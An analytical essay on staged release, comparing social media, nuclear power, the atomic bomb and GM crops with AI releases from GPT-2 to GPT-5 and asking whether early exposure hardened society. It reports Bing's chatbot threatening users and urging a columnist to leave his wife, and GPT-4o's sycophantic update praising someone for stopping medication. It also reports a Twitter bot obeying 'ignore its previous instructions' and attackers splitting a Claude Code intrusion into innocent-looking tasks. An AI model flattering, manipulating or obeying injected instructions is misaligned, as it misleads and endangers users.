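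A smaller study of 408 adolescents, mostly in New South Wales, found much the same. More than 85 per cent of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms after three months, according to BMJ Group. But daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16, whom the law does not cover. This suggests the limit had some effect on the older children it covers, though the sample was small and daily use did not change among 12- and 13-year-olds.

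Opinions changed more than behaviour. In the eSafety survey, the share of children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85 to 74 per cent, and the share of parents who felt they had to allow what other parents allowed fell from 23 to 17 per cent. If these changes last, they may matter more than the early account figures, because families find it hard to refuse a child something that every other child has. But the survey had no comparison group of people not covered by the law, and a national advertising campaign was running at the same time.

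The first three months of the age limit show how difficult it is to withdraw a technology from people who already rely on it. It is too early to judge whether the limit improves children's health, and weak enforcement makes the first results a poor test of the idea. In October 2026 the communications minister said she expected the regulator to take five platforms to court, and the government had already doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook, TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. In November the country's highest court heard two constitutional challenges to the law. Noah Jones, a teenage campaigner, called social media "the modern town square" in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. Few people would have said that about Facebook in 2005, when restricting it would have met little opposition.

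### Nuclear power

Social media became hard to change because so many people used it. Electricity companies committed to nuclear power much earlier in its development, by signing contracts for reactors that nobody had yet built or run.

America's first full-scale civilian nuclear power station opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957 and could produce 60 megawatts. A few larger plants followed. In 1963 General Electric offered to build one at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price low enough to compete with coal. General Electric and its rival Westinghouse sold more plants on similar terms and lost hundreds of millions of dollars on them, but buyers took the prices as evidence that nuclear power was cheap. In 1966 and 1967 American utilities ordered about 50 reactors, many without a fixed price. Some were designed to produce more than 1,000 megawatts each, while the largest commercial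 reactor then running in the country produced less than 300.

In *Light Water* (1978), Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian traced this rush and found that manufacturers, utilities and government officials had repeated one another's optimistic forecasts until people treated the forecasts as experience. A reactor took years to build, so a utility could order several before it learned what the first would cost. According to the Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008), 75 American reactors begun between 1966 and 1977 cost on average about three times their original estimates, even without interest. Utilities eventually cancelled more than 100 reactors.

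Nuclear plant costs had already far outrun the estimates by 1978, when Bupp and Derian published their book. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 raised them further. Many in the industry blame the overruns on regulators, who kept changing the safety requirements while plants were under construction, especially after that accident. But some of the new requirements came from experience that the industry had not waited for. In 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and started a fire that disabled several safety systems. Regulators then wrote much stricter fire rules, which owners had to apply to dozens of plants already designed or built.

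France avoided many of America's problems. One state-owned utility ordered a long series of similar reactors, and the rules changed less often. In *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010), Arnulf Grubler estimated that real construction costs still rose substantially over the programme. He called this "negative learning" because costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. In *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power* (2015), Lina Escobar Rangel and François Lévêque used figures from France's national auditor and found a smaller rise. They also found that costs fell when the utility repeated a reactor of the same size and type.

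They found that builders learned by repeating a design and lost some of what they had learned each time they moved to a larger or different one. That may be what went wrong in the United States, where utilities had gone from small plants to giant ones in a few years and bought many different designs, so they had little chance to repeat any of them. This was the kind of entrenchment that worried Collingridge, and it happened before most of the plants had produced any electricity.

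### The atomic bomb

The United States developed nuclear weapons in secret because it feared that Germany would build them first. More than 100,000 people worked on the project at its peak, most of them without knowing its purpose. Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president in April 1945.

In June, after Germany had surrendered, a committee at the University of Chicago led by the physicist James Franck sent the government a report against using the bomb on Japan without warning. The committee proposed first showing the weapon to representatives of many countries, in a desert or on a barren island. The Franck report argued that the United States would lose the trust it needed to negotiate international control if it launched a surprise attack. The committee also warned that secrecy could not protect America's lead for more than a few years, because Soviet scientists knew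 enough to repeat the work.

Four senior scientists advising the government, including Robert Oppenheimer, reported a few days later that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. Officials also objected that the bomb might fail in front of observers and that the United States would have very few bombs. The public first learned of nuclear weapons on 6 August 1945, when Truman announced the destruction of Hiroshima. Estimates of the deaths there and in Nagasaki by the end of the year range from about 110,000 to more than 200,000.

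In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities, from uranium mining onwards. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of a violator, and the United States would give up its bombs only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterwards. In July, during the talks, the American navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. A UN commission endorsed the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

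Franck's committee was right about how long the lead would last, but it is much less certain that a demonstration would have led to an agreement. The Soviet Union already had spies inside the American project and had begun work on its own bomb, and Stalin had strong reasons to want one however he learned of it. The committee itself expected an arms race to begin as soon as anyone demonstrated the weapon, unless governments had already reached an agreement. The worst effect of secrecy was that it kept American voters, nearly all of Congress and most allied governments out of the decision, while Stalin knew about the project through his spies.

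Sudden exposure may also have had one good effect. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and some scholars think the horror of Hiroshima helped create a taboo against using one. Fear of retaliation could also explain why none has been used. If the taboo did help, it formed after two cities were destroyed, which is the sort of mistake that staging is supposed to avoid.

### Genetically modified crops

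GM food reached European shoppers in two different ways in 1996. In February, two British supermarkets began selling a clearly labelled purée made from GM tomatoes. It cost less than ordinary tomato purée and sold well. That autumn, Europe began importing American soya beans that Monsanto had modified to survive its weedkiller. European regulators had approved the beans, but American exporters mixed them with ordinary ones, and soya was an ingredient in thousands of processed foods, so shoppers could not easily avoid them. The beans made weed control easier for farmers but offered shoppers no visible benefit.

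Protests grew, and by 1999 most big British supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own products, including the purée. The European Union approved no new GM crops or foods from late 1998 to 2004 because a group of member states blocked them. Meanwhile, American farmers were planting GM varieties on about half of their soya land by 2000 and on over 90 per cent by the 2010s.

The lack of benefit to shoppers cannot explain the difference by itself, since American shoppers gained no more from the soya than Europeans did. Americans accepted it partly because many did not know they were eating it. In a 2006 survey for the Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology, only about a quarter of Americans thought they had ever eaten GM food, though nearly all must have.

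Trust in regulators probably mattered more. In March 1996, a few months before the soya arrived, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or "mad cow disease", after years of saying that beef was safe. George Gaskell and colleagues found in *Worlds apart?* (1999) that Americans trusted their food regulators more than Europeans did. Yet the labelled purée kept selling after the BSE announcement, so distrust did not make Europeans refuse every GM product. They seem to have objected most when others made the choice for them.

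Political institutions and business interests also mattered. American regulators had decided in 1992 to treat most GM foods much like other foods, whereas in Europe a few governments could hold up an approval for years. Some economists add that European chemical companies had less reason to defend GM crops, which might replace pesticides they sold. These explanations fit together fairly well, since campaigners found an audience among a distrustful public, and governments could act on the protests through the approval system.

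Early exposure led to a lasting rejection of GM food in Europe without evidence that the food had hurt people. *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016), a review by the American National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, found no substantiated evidence that GM foods were less safe to eat than conventional ones. The first large-scale encounter made many Europeans less comfortable with the technology, whereas supporters of gradual release usually assume that early exposure will make people more comfortable. Later products with clearer benefits faced the rules and suspicions that followed the soya.

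The EU still requires approval for each GM crop and labels on most food that contains one. It imports large amounts of GM soya for animal feed, but its farmers grow only one GM crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Since 2015 national governments have been able to ban the cultivation of approved crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to exempt many gene-edited plants from most of these rules, if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. The agreement would require labels on seed but not on food.

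## What have AI developers learned from releasing in stages?

OpenAI first tried staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model that few people outside AI research used. OpenAI had trained it on 8 million web pages, and it could continue almost any passage a user gave it by predicting one word after another. Its text could stay coherent for a page or more, but users often needed several attempts to get a good result, and the model sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

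### GPT-2 from February to November 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019) announced that the company would withhold the full GPT-2 model because of "concerns about malicious applications" and release only a version about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing emails. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the full model, but it expected the decision to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

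In February OpenAI did not commit to releasing the full model. It called its decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months. In May it first described a plan to publish larger versions one at a time, studying the effects of each before publishing the next. Meanwhile, selected researchers could work with the unreleased versions.

The versions differed in their number of parameters, or weights. In a Cornell University survey, people rated how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

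| Release date in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | – |
| 3 May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| 20 August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Before the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size of the model, how soon others would publish something similar, how much demand there was for good uses, and whether anyone was misusing the small version. It concluded that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million version.

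In an earlier Cornell test, 72 per cent of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist would, so the test did not measure the model working alone. In the August post that released the 774-million version, OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. By November, it was treating the small gap between the last two credibility scores as a reason to publish the largest version. But if a company compares each version only with the one before, small increases can add up to a large one without any single release looking risky.

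Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained GPT-2 further on texts from four ideologies (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and got it to produce propaganda for each. The experiment showed that extremists could use the model to produce propaganda, but it didn't show that any of them had.

Reliable detection would have made the release safer, but OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the text from the largest version. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them written by a machine, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both kinds will catch 9,500 of the machine's posts and wrongly flag 49,500 written by people. OpenAI published the detector anyway to help researchers, but acknowledged that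 this would also help people evade it.

OpenAI also watched public forums for misuse. It found people discussing misuse but not carrying it out, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its report on the whole process. In November it said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but added that it could not be aware of every threat.

### The copies

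By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI also released similar models in stages. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, rebuilt the largest version of GPT-2 on Google's specialised chips. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the job as a long struggle with bad documentation. Leahy had planned to publish his model, but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI. He thought the field should get used to caution before somebody built a model that really was dangerous.

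A group at Brown University disagreed with OpenAI's strategy and in August published its own model with 1.5 billion parameters. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that the strategy depended on the model being hard to copy, and two master's students with no experience of language modelling had just copied it. By November, even larger models were in circulation. OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field one complete example of a staged release to study, so the last stage was mostly practice for future releases.

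### Was the caution misplaced?

OpenAI now treats the episode as a useful mistake. Its 2025 safety statement attributed the caution to the old expectation of a sudden jump to AGI. Altman later called the worry misplaced, but he credits it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment.

Miles Brundage, who helped plan the release, rejected this account. In *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Nolan (2025) quotes him as saying that GPT-2's launch was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI released the model in increments and shared what it learned each time. He also said that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution, and that none of that caution depended on expecting a jump.

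The documents from 2019 mostly support Brundage. OpenAI's stated reasons were about spam, impersonation and fake news, and in May it adopted a plan to learn from each version before releasing the next. But his "100%" is too strong for February, when OpenAI had no such plan. OpenAI also wrote in February that it expected safety concerns to grow and hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study, so the idea that it was practising for more powerful systems dates from the time of the release.

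In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that critics had wanted OpenAI to publish the full GPT-2 model at once, when nobody knew what would happen. He thinks the worries about the model look silly only in hindsight, and that the purpose of iterative deployment is to test such worries while the developer can still turn the system off. GPT-2 only partly fits that description, because OpenAI published the weights at every stage and so could have cancelled the next release but not withdrawn the previous one.

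The lack of known misuse during those nine months is poor evidence for either side, because it would be expected if staging had worked, if GPT-2 had been harmless, or if spammers had secretly used the model on their own computers. The period after the full release is more informative. From November 2019 anyone could download the full model, and no wave of GPT-2 propaganda or fraud came to light in the following years. So staging probably prevented very little harm.

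That doesn't make the decision unreasonable. In February 2019 OpenAI had a model that wrote much better than its predecessors and no data on what people would do with it, and the delay kept researchers from using the largest versions for only a few months. The experiment was weaker because OpenAI never said what result would make it stop. It wrote in August that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plans, but gave no threshold. Mowshowitz argues that iterative deployment is worthwhile only if the developer uses it partly to work out when to stop, and the GPT-2 release could not show whether OpenAI would have stopped.

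The company also chose its own partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a report from Stanford University, suggested that a neutral "staged release board" should decide who gets early access. Auditors could then publish unflattering results without fearing that the developer would shut them out of the next trial.

### What customers did with GPT-3

OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, private. From June 2020, approved customers used the model through the company's API, which let OpenAI see what people were doing with it. OpenAI had not been able to do this with GPT-2.

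OpenAI had prepared mainly for people to use GPT-3 for political disinformation. In earlier propaganda campaigns, people had written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at a time. It then let a small number of customers generate longer texts and found that the limits had made little difference to how often people broke its rules. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company came to think that short posts that make misleading content look popular might be the greater danger.

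By 2022 OpenAI had stopped hundreds of people who were trying to misuse GPT-3. Many were doing so in ways that OpenAI had not expected, or had not expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products or acting out racist fantasies. Laboratory tests could easily have shown that GPT-3 could write such things, but not which of its many abilities people would want to abuse.

Fixing a harm discovered after release can create new problems, as happened with AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. In 2021 OpenAI discovered that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it told Latitude, the game's developer, to stop them. Latitude's new filter was so crude that it reportedly flagged a mention of an eight-year-old laptop, and players were angry to learn that staff might read their private stories.

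Some of these lessons reached later models. OpenAI admitted that it had filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data less aggressively than it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project. It later built classifiers to detect hate speech, threats of violence and other banned content in customers' use, then used them to clean the training data for new models. It trained InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions, largely on requests customers had sent. OpenAI also found that standard academic tests often missed the problems it was seeing. Some measured only a narrow kind of bias, and others used multiple-choice questions, which nobody was asking GPT-3 in practice.

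OpenAI concluded that deployment had taught it far more than research alone could have. It had an interest in saying so, and it published no figures on how much misuse occurred or how much its safeguards reduced it. Still, the examples are specific, and several show OpenAI correcting its own earlier judgement. They are the best early evidence that a developer can learn from users and apply the lesson to the next model.

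### Stable Diffusion

When the weights of Stable Diffusion leaked in August 2022, Stability AI lost most of the hosted trial it had planned. Solaiman cites the leak as a reason to put safety measures in place before a staged release begins. She notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years, far longer than Stability AI had.

The leak probably changed little by itself, because Stability AI published the weights officially that same month. The more serious problem was that the company couldn't change the copies people already had, whatever it learned afterwards. The official release came with a filter for sexual images that users could disable with a small change to the code. In November 2022 the company released version 2.0, trained on data with most sexual images removed. Many users complained that the new version was worse at drawing people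 and kept using the older ones.

In 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported that offenders were using openly available image models on their own computers to make sexual images of children. That December, Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 confirmed images of child abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train early versions of these models. A developer could have found these images before training or releasing a model by checking the dataset against the same databases of known abuse images that the Stanford researchers used.

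### Bing's long conversations

Microsoft opened a chatbot in its Bing search engine to a limited group on 7 February 2023, ten weeks after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the chatbot insulted or threatened them. During a two-hour exchange with Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* columnist, it wrote that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

Microsoft said that conversations of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it had not fully foreseen people chatting with a search engine for entertainment. On 17 February it limited each conversation to five questions, then relaxed the limit as it made improvements. This is how the strategy is supposed to work. The system was still in preview, the failure embarrassed Microsoft but apparently did little lasting harm, and the company could change the product for everyone at once.

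But Microsoft had already been testing a similar chatbot on a smaller scale in India. In November 2022, a user there complained on one of the company's support forums about rude and belligerent replies from a chatbot called "Sidney", almost the same as the code name that Bing's users later uncovered. Either nobody who could delay Bing's launch saw the complaint, or those who did thought it didn't matter.

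Bing ran on an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released its own version in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* explains that the company had been testing and adjusting the model since training finished in August 2022. OpenAI's version caused no comparable scandal, which suggests that careful work before release could have prevented much of what happened at Bing. A single tester could have found that long conversations went wrong by chatting for two hours, without a release to a million users.

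### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had far more experience by 25 April 2025, when it finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version agreed with almost anything. Users posted examples of it praising foolish business ideas and congratulating someone for stopping their medication. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The company's standard tests had given good results, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it released the update on the basis of the test results and the users' response.

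The update had passed a small trial, but the results had misled OpenAI. People enjoy being flattered, so a trial that measures whether they like a model will favour one that flatters them. OpenAI also thought that its use of public feedback was partly to blame. It had started to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its replies, which probably weakened the other signals that had kept sycophancy in check.

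The sycophancy was foreseeable. Researchers at Anthropic had measured it in language models in 2022 and found in 2023 that training on human preferences could encourage it. OpenAI had itself published guidelines against sycophancy in its models. A simple test would probably have caught the problem, and OpenAI promised to add one. It also promised to treat a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if the scores were good, and to give more weight to testers' impressions.

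OpenAI seems to have kept at least part of that promise. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model gave sycophantic replies to less than 6 per cent of questions designed to provoke them, down from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o. These were its own tests, but they covered what it had failed to measure in April. Some users found GPT-5 cold and wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI returned it to paying customers within days. It did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good until February 2026, and the users most attached to the model objected most strongly, so even a hosted model can be hard to withdraw.

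Restoring the previous version did not remove every danger. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the update, after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI that August, arguing that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, but on the day they sued, it acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. Two and a half years earlier, Microsoft had publicly reported problems with long conversations in a product built on OpenAI's model.

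In 2022, OpenAI and two rival developers recommended in OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* that companies publish their lessons so that others could use them. Microsoft published its lesson about long conversations, but treated the problem as one of confusion and tone. Limiting the number of questions hid the weakness but didn't fix it. A company that wanted longer conversations had to solve the problem again, and by then its users were confiding in the product.

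### What only public use could reveal

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's users had conversations in a given week that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With more than 800 million weekly users, that is over a million people. At that rate, a trial with 2,000 users would probably have included at least one such person in a week. OpenAI could therefore have learned from a small trial that these conversations happened, although it needed a large public to measure how common they were. It worked with more than 170 clinicians to improve GPT-5's replies, and reported better results in long conversations too, but it could have started that work much earlier.

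Public use is harder to replace as a way to learn what people want to do with a model. OpenAI could not have worked out from GPT-3 alone that its customers would want to advertise fake cures. It also said, in its account of the GPT-4o failure, that far more people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice than a year before. Habits like that form only once people have a product and have learned to trust it, so a tester who imitates a lonely user for an afternoon can't show how a real one would behave after six months.

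Determined attackers are also hard to imitate. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. The attackers pretended to be security testers and split the operation into small tasks that each looked innocent. Because Anthropic hosted the model, it could see the attack and stop it by closing their accounts. It also warned the victims and improved its detection of similar patterns. But the victims had already been harmed, and Anthropic learned only about the attackers it caught.

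Developers of hosted systems have usually met one of the five conditions, being able to undo a release, at least for the system itself. They have done much worse at noticing harm and acting on it before the next stage. At Microsoft and OpenAI, a user or tester had raised a concern before the launch, and the company went ahead. More users would not have helped with that, but a rule requiring someone to investigate the complaint might have.

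Lessons from one release have also been less likely to hold when the next system did something new. Robert Trager, of the University of Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a company releases very often and changes little each time, and he doubted that this would describe OpenAI's future systems. The history of "prompt injection" supports his point. In September 2022, people found that they could make a GPT-3 bot on Twitter post nonsense by telling it to ignore its previous instructions. The incident did little harm and made the problem widely known among developers. In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that the problem was unlikely ever to be fully solved. By then the company offered a browser in which ChatGPT could read a user's email and act on it.

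## Has early exposure made society more robust?

Supporters of iterative deployment also expect people and institutions to become harder to fool or defraud because they met weaker AI first. Some studies that bear on this claim measure awareness, such as whether people know that software can copy a voice, and others measure use, such as how many students use a chatbot. Few measure whether the same capability now does less harm. Awareness doesn't guarantee that it will, since a mother who knows about voice cloning can still send money when a cloned voice of her son begs for it.

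### Spotting AI-made material

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a systematic review, found that people on average do not reliably beat chance at recognising AI-made material. They did best with voices and worst with text. Yet the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study in which people mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80 per cent of cases. The report also concludes that AI content has become harder to tell from real content since January 2025. If exposure is making people better at recognising AI content, the models seem to be improving at least as fast.

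People who often use AI for writing are much better at recognising AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked nine freelancers to judge whether 60 articles were written by a human or by AI. Half were by GPT-4o. The four freelancers who rarely or never used AI for writing caught 57 per cent of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing, although they felt confident. The five who often used AI for writing caught 93 per cent and wrongly flagged about 4 per cent.

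This is the best evidence that familiarity helps, but it comes from nine people, and nobody assigned them to use AI or avoid it. People who are good at judging prose may be more likely to take editing work that involves AI. Russell and colleagues also recruited four of the five heavy users because they resembled an early participant who had done very well.

The skill mostly carried over to a newer model. Four of the five readers still caught at least 87 per cent of the articles by OpenAI's o1-pro. The fifth had also reached that level in each of three earlier tests, but caught only 17 per cent this time, and none when the researchers prompted the model to sound more human. That reader had relied too much on informal writing as a sign of a human author.

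Casual exposure to AI-generated content may make people more confident that they can spot it without making them more accurate, because someone scrolling through a news feed doesn't find out which items came from a machine. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people overrate their skill because they remember the fakes they caught and often never notice the ones that fooled them. People who edit AI text for a living get feedback on every job, since they know which text was machine-written.

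Spotting AI-made text may also be the wrong skill to measure. *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (2026) found that recognising a text as AI-made and judging whether to believe it seem to be independent, so a reader who can tell that a chatbot wrote advice about a fake cure may still follow it.

### Inoculation against misinformation

Inoculation theory, from psychology, holds that people resist manipulation better if someone first warns them about it and shows them a weakened example with an explanation of the trick. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies the theory to AI and argues that people need to experience AI's failures, not just hear about them. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) suggests that repeated exposure to AI text may itself work as an inoculation.

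Researchers have tested inoculation mostly against ordinary misinformation. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues made five short videos about techniques used in misinformation, such as scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language (*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, 2022). The videos made viewers better at recognising the techniques in six randomised trials with 6,464 people and a field study on YouTube with 22,632.

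The effect fades, sometimes within days. *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation* (Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 11,759 people. The table gives effect sizes in standard deviations, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.8 large.

| Type of inoculation | Immediately | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days |
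|---|---|---|---|
| Text about the scientific consensus on climate change | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| A game in which players spread fake news | 0.78 | 0.24 (not statistically significant) | No clear effect |
| A short video about emotional language | 0.30 | – | 0.23 |

The video's result is less secure than it looks, because Maertens and colleagues elsewhere describe its effect as losing significance within two weeks. How much people remembered of the lesson predicted how long it protected them. A second video that repeated the content after nine days kept the effect at full strength, while one that repeated only the warning did little. On this evidence, any protection from seeing one bad deepfake in 2023 would have worn off long ago, but people who encounter AI every week might have their protection renewed regularly.

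People also find it easier to recognise a trick when a researcher asks about it than to notice it unprompted. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) had people scroll through a simulated feed and showed some of them the video on emotional language partway through. The video reduced the sharing of manipulative posts only when researchers had written every post in the feed to test that one technique. The effect disappeared when the feed used real tweets or included other kinds of manipulation. But *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic* (McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 2,430 people in Britain in which inoculation reduced engagement with real misinformation on a simulated platform.

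Testing whether inoculation changes real behaviour has proved difficult. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, aimed video advertisements at 967,640 users of X and found no meaningful change in what they posted. But only about 7.5 per cent of these users could have seen a video, and the researchers did not know which users they were, so the result is weak evidence on whether inoculation works.

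In all these trials, the researchers chose the example, weakened it and explained how it worked. Iterative deployment differs in an important way, because a company that releases a mediocre chatbot or image generator usually provides the example without the explanation.

### Doubting what is true

Awareness of fakes can also do harm. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether politicians can escape a real scandal by calling the evidence fake. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults learned of real scandals involving four politicians. Some then read a made-up statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation or a deepfake.

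Falsely calling a scandal misinformation helped politicians keep support when people had read about the scandal. In one of the experiments, 44 per cent of those who read only the report said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who also read the denial, according to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*. Claiming misinformation helped the politician more than apologising or saying nothing did, even among supporters of the other party.

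In the experiments, falsely denying video evidence of a scandal mostly failed. The denials did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal and had no general effect on trust in the media. These results make the liar's dividend look smaller than many people feared, but the experiments took place before anyone could easily make convincing video from a written prompt. As more people learn that video can be fake, politicians may find it easier to deny real footage. In August 2024, Donald Trump falsely claimed that a photograph of a crowd greeting Kamala Harris at a Detroit airport was AI-made.

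Teaching people to spot fakes can also make them doubt what is real. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), a paper about Sudan, notes the criticism that inoculation games make people more sceptical of everything instead of better at telling true from false. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier training programme made people almost 20 percentage points better at identifying AI-made faces but 5 points worse at identifying real ones.

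Kamali and colleagues avoided this. They gave 32 American intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson with examples of real and AI-made images, and tested them on different sets of images before and after. Overall accuracy rose 9 points from 72 per cent, mostly because the analysts got better at recognising real photographs. The sample was small, and the second test came straight after the lesson. Still, the study shows that people can get better at telling real images from AI-made ones without becoming more suspicious, at least when an expert teaches them.

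### The elections of 2024 and after

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which an AI copy of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. Within three weeks, federal regulators ruled that existing limits on automated calls covered AI voices, and they later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. A crude fake had prompted the authorities to clarify the law before the general election, which is roughly how the strategy is meant to work.

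The wave of AI deception that many people expected that year did not arrive. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor studied 78 political deepfakes and found no intent to deceive in half of them. They thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in Britain found no evidence that AI-made disinformation had changed the result of the American election, but noted that there was little data on its effect on voters.

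These studies count fakes or look for large effects. They cannot show that voters had become harder to fool, because other factors could also explain a year with few fakes or little effect. Campaigns already had cheaper ways to mislead people, most voters had firm opinions, and the fakes were often poor.

By the 2026 midterm campaign, American politicians had become more comfortable using generative AI themselves. In October 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee published an AI-made video, with a small label, of the Democratic leader Chuck Schumer speaking words he had given to a news outlet only in print. Familiarity may have made such videos less shocking without making them less misleading, much as Americans came to accept road deaths.

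### Voice cloning and the banks

Fraud is a better test than elections because victims' financial losses can be counted. In early 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox used an AI copy of his own voice to get into his account at Lloyds Bank, which let customers identify themselves by voice. This was the kind of early exposure supporters hope for, a public failure in which nobody lost money. Yet in July 2025 Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint as proof of identity, which he found terrifying.

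In early 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong sent fraudsters about $25 million after a video call with what appeared to be senior colleagues. Americans reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud of all kinds in 2024, a quarter more than in 2023, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The number of reports barely changed, but 38 per cent of the people who reported fraud had lost money, up from 27 per cent. These figures don't separate AI fraud from other fraud, so they can't show how much of the increase AI caused, but they don't suggest that the public is becoming harder to defraud.

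In Britain, losses from scams that trick customers into sending money themselves fell from £583 million in 2021 to £451 million in 2024, according to the banking trade body UK Finance, but rose by about 12 per cent in the first half of 2025. Since 2020 the largest banks have checked whether the name a customer enters matches the receiving account. Since October 2024 banks have also had to refund most victims, which gives them a strong reason to stop suspicious payments.

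The account check also works against AI-assisted scams, but Britain introduced it because of ordinary fraud, before convincing voice cloning was widely available. It is good evidence that institutions can reduce harm, but weak evidence that early exposure to AI led them to do so.

### Schools and universities

Education is the clearest case of a weak AI system leading institutions to change. New York City blocked ChatGPT on school networks in January 2023 and reversed the decision that May. In surveys by the Higher Education Policy Institute, the share of British undergraduates using generative AI in assessed work rose from 53 per cent in 2024 to 88 per cent in 2025.

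Many teachers first tried to detect AI writing. In 2023, Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading secretly submitted GPT-4's answers to unsupervised online psychology exams, and markers missed 94 per cent of them. Software did not solve the problem either. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found that year that detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 per cent of essays by non-native English speakers.

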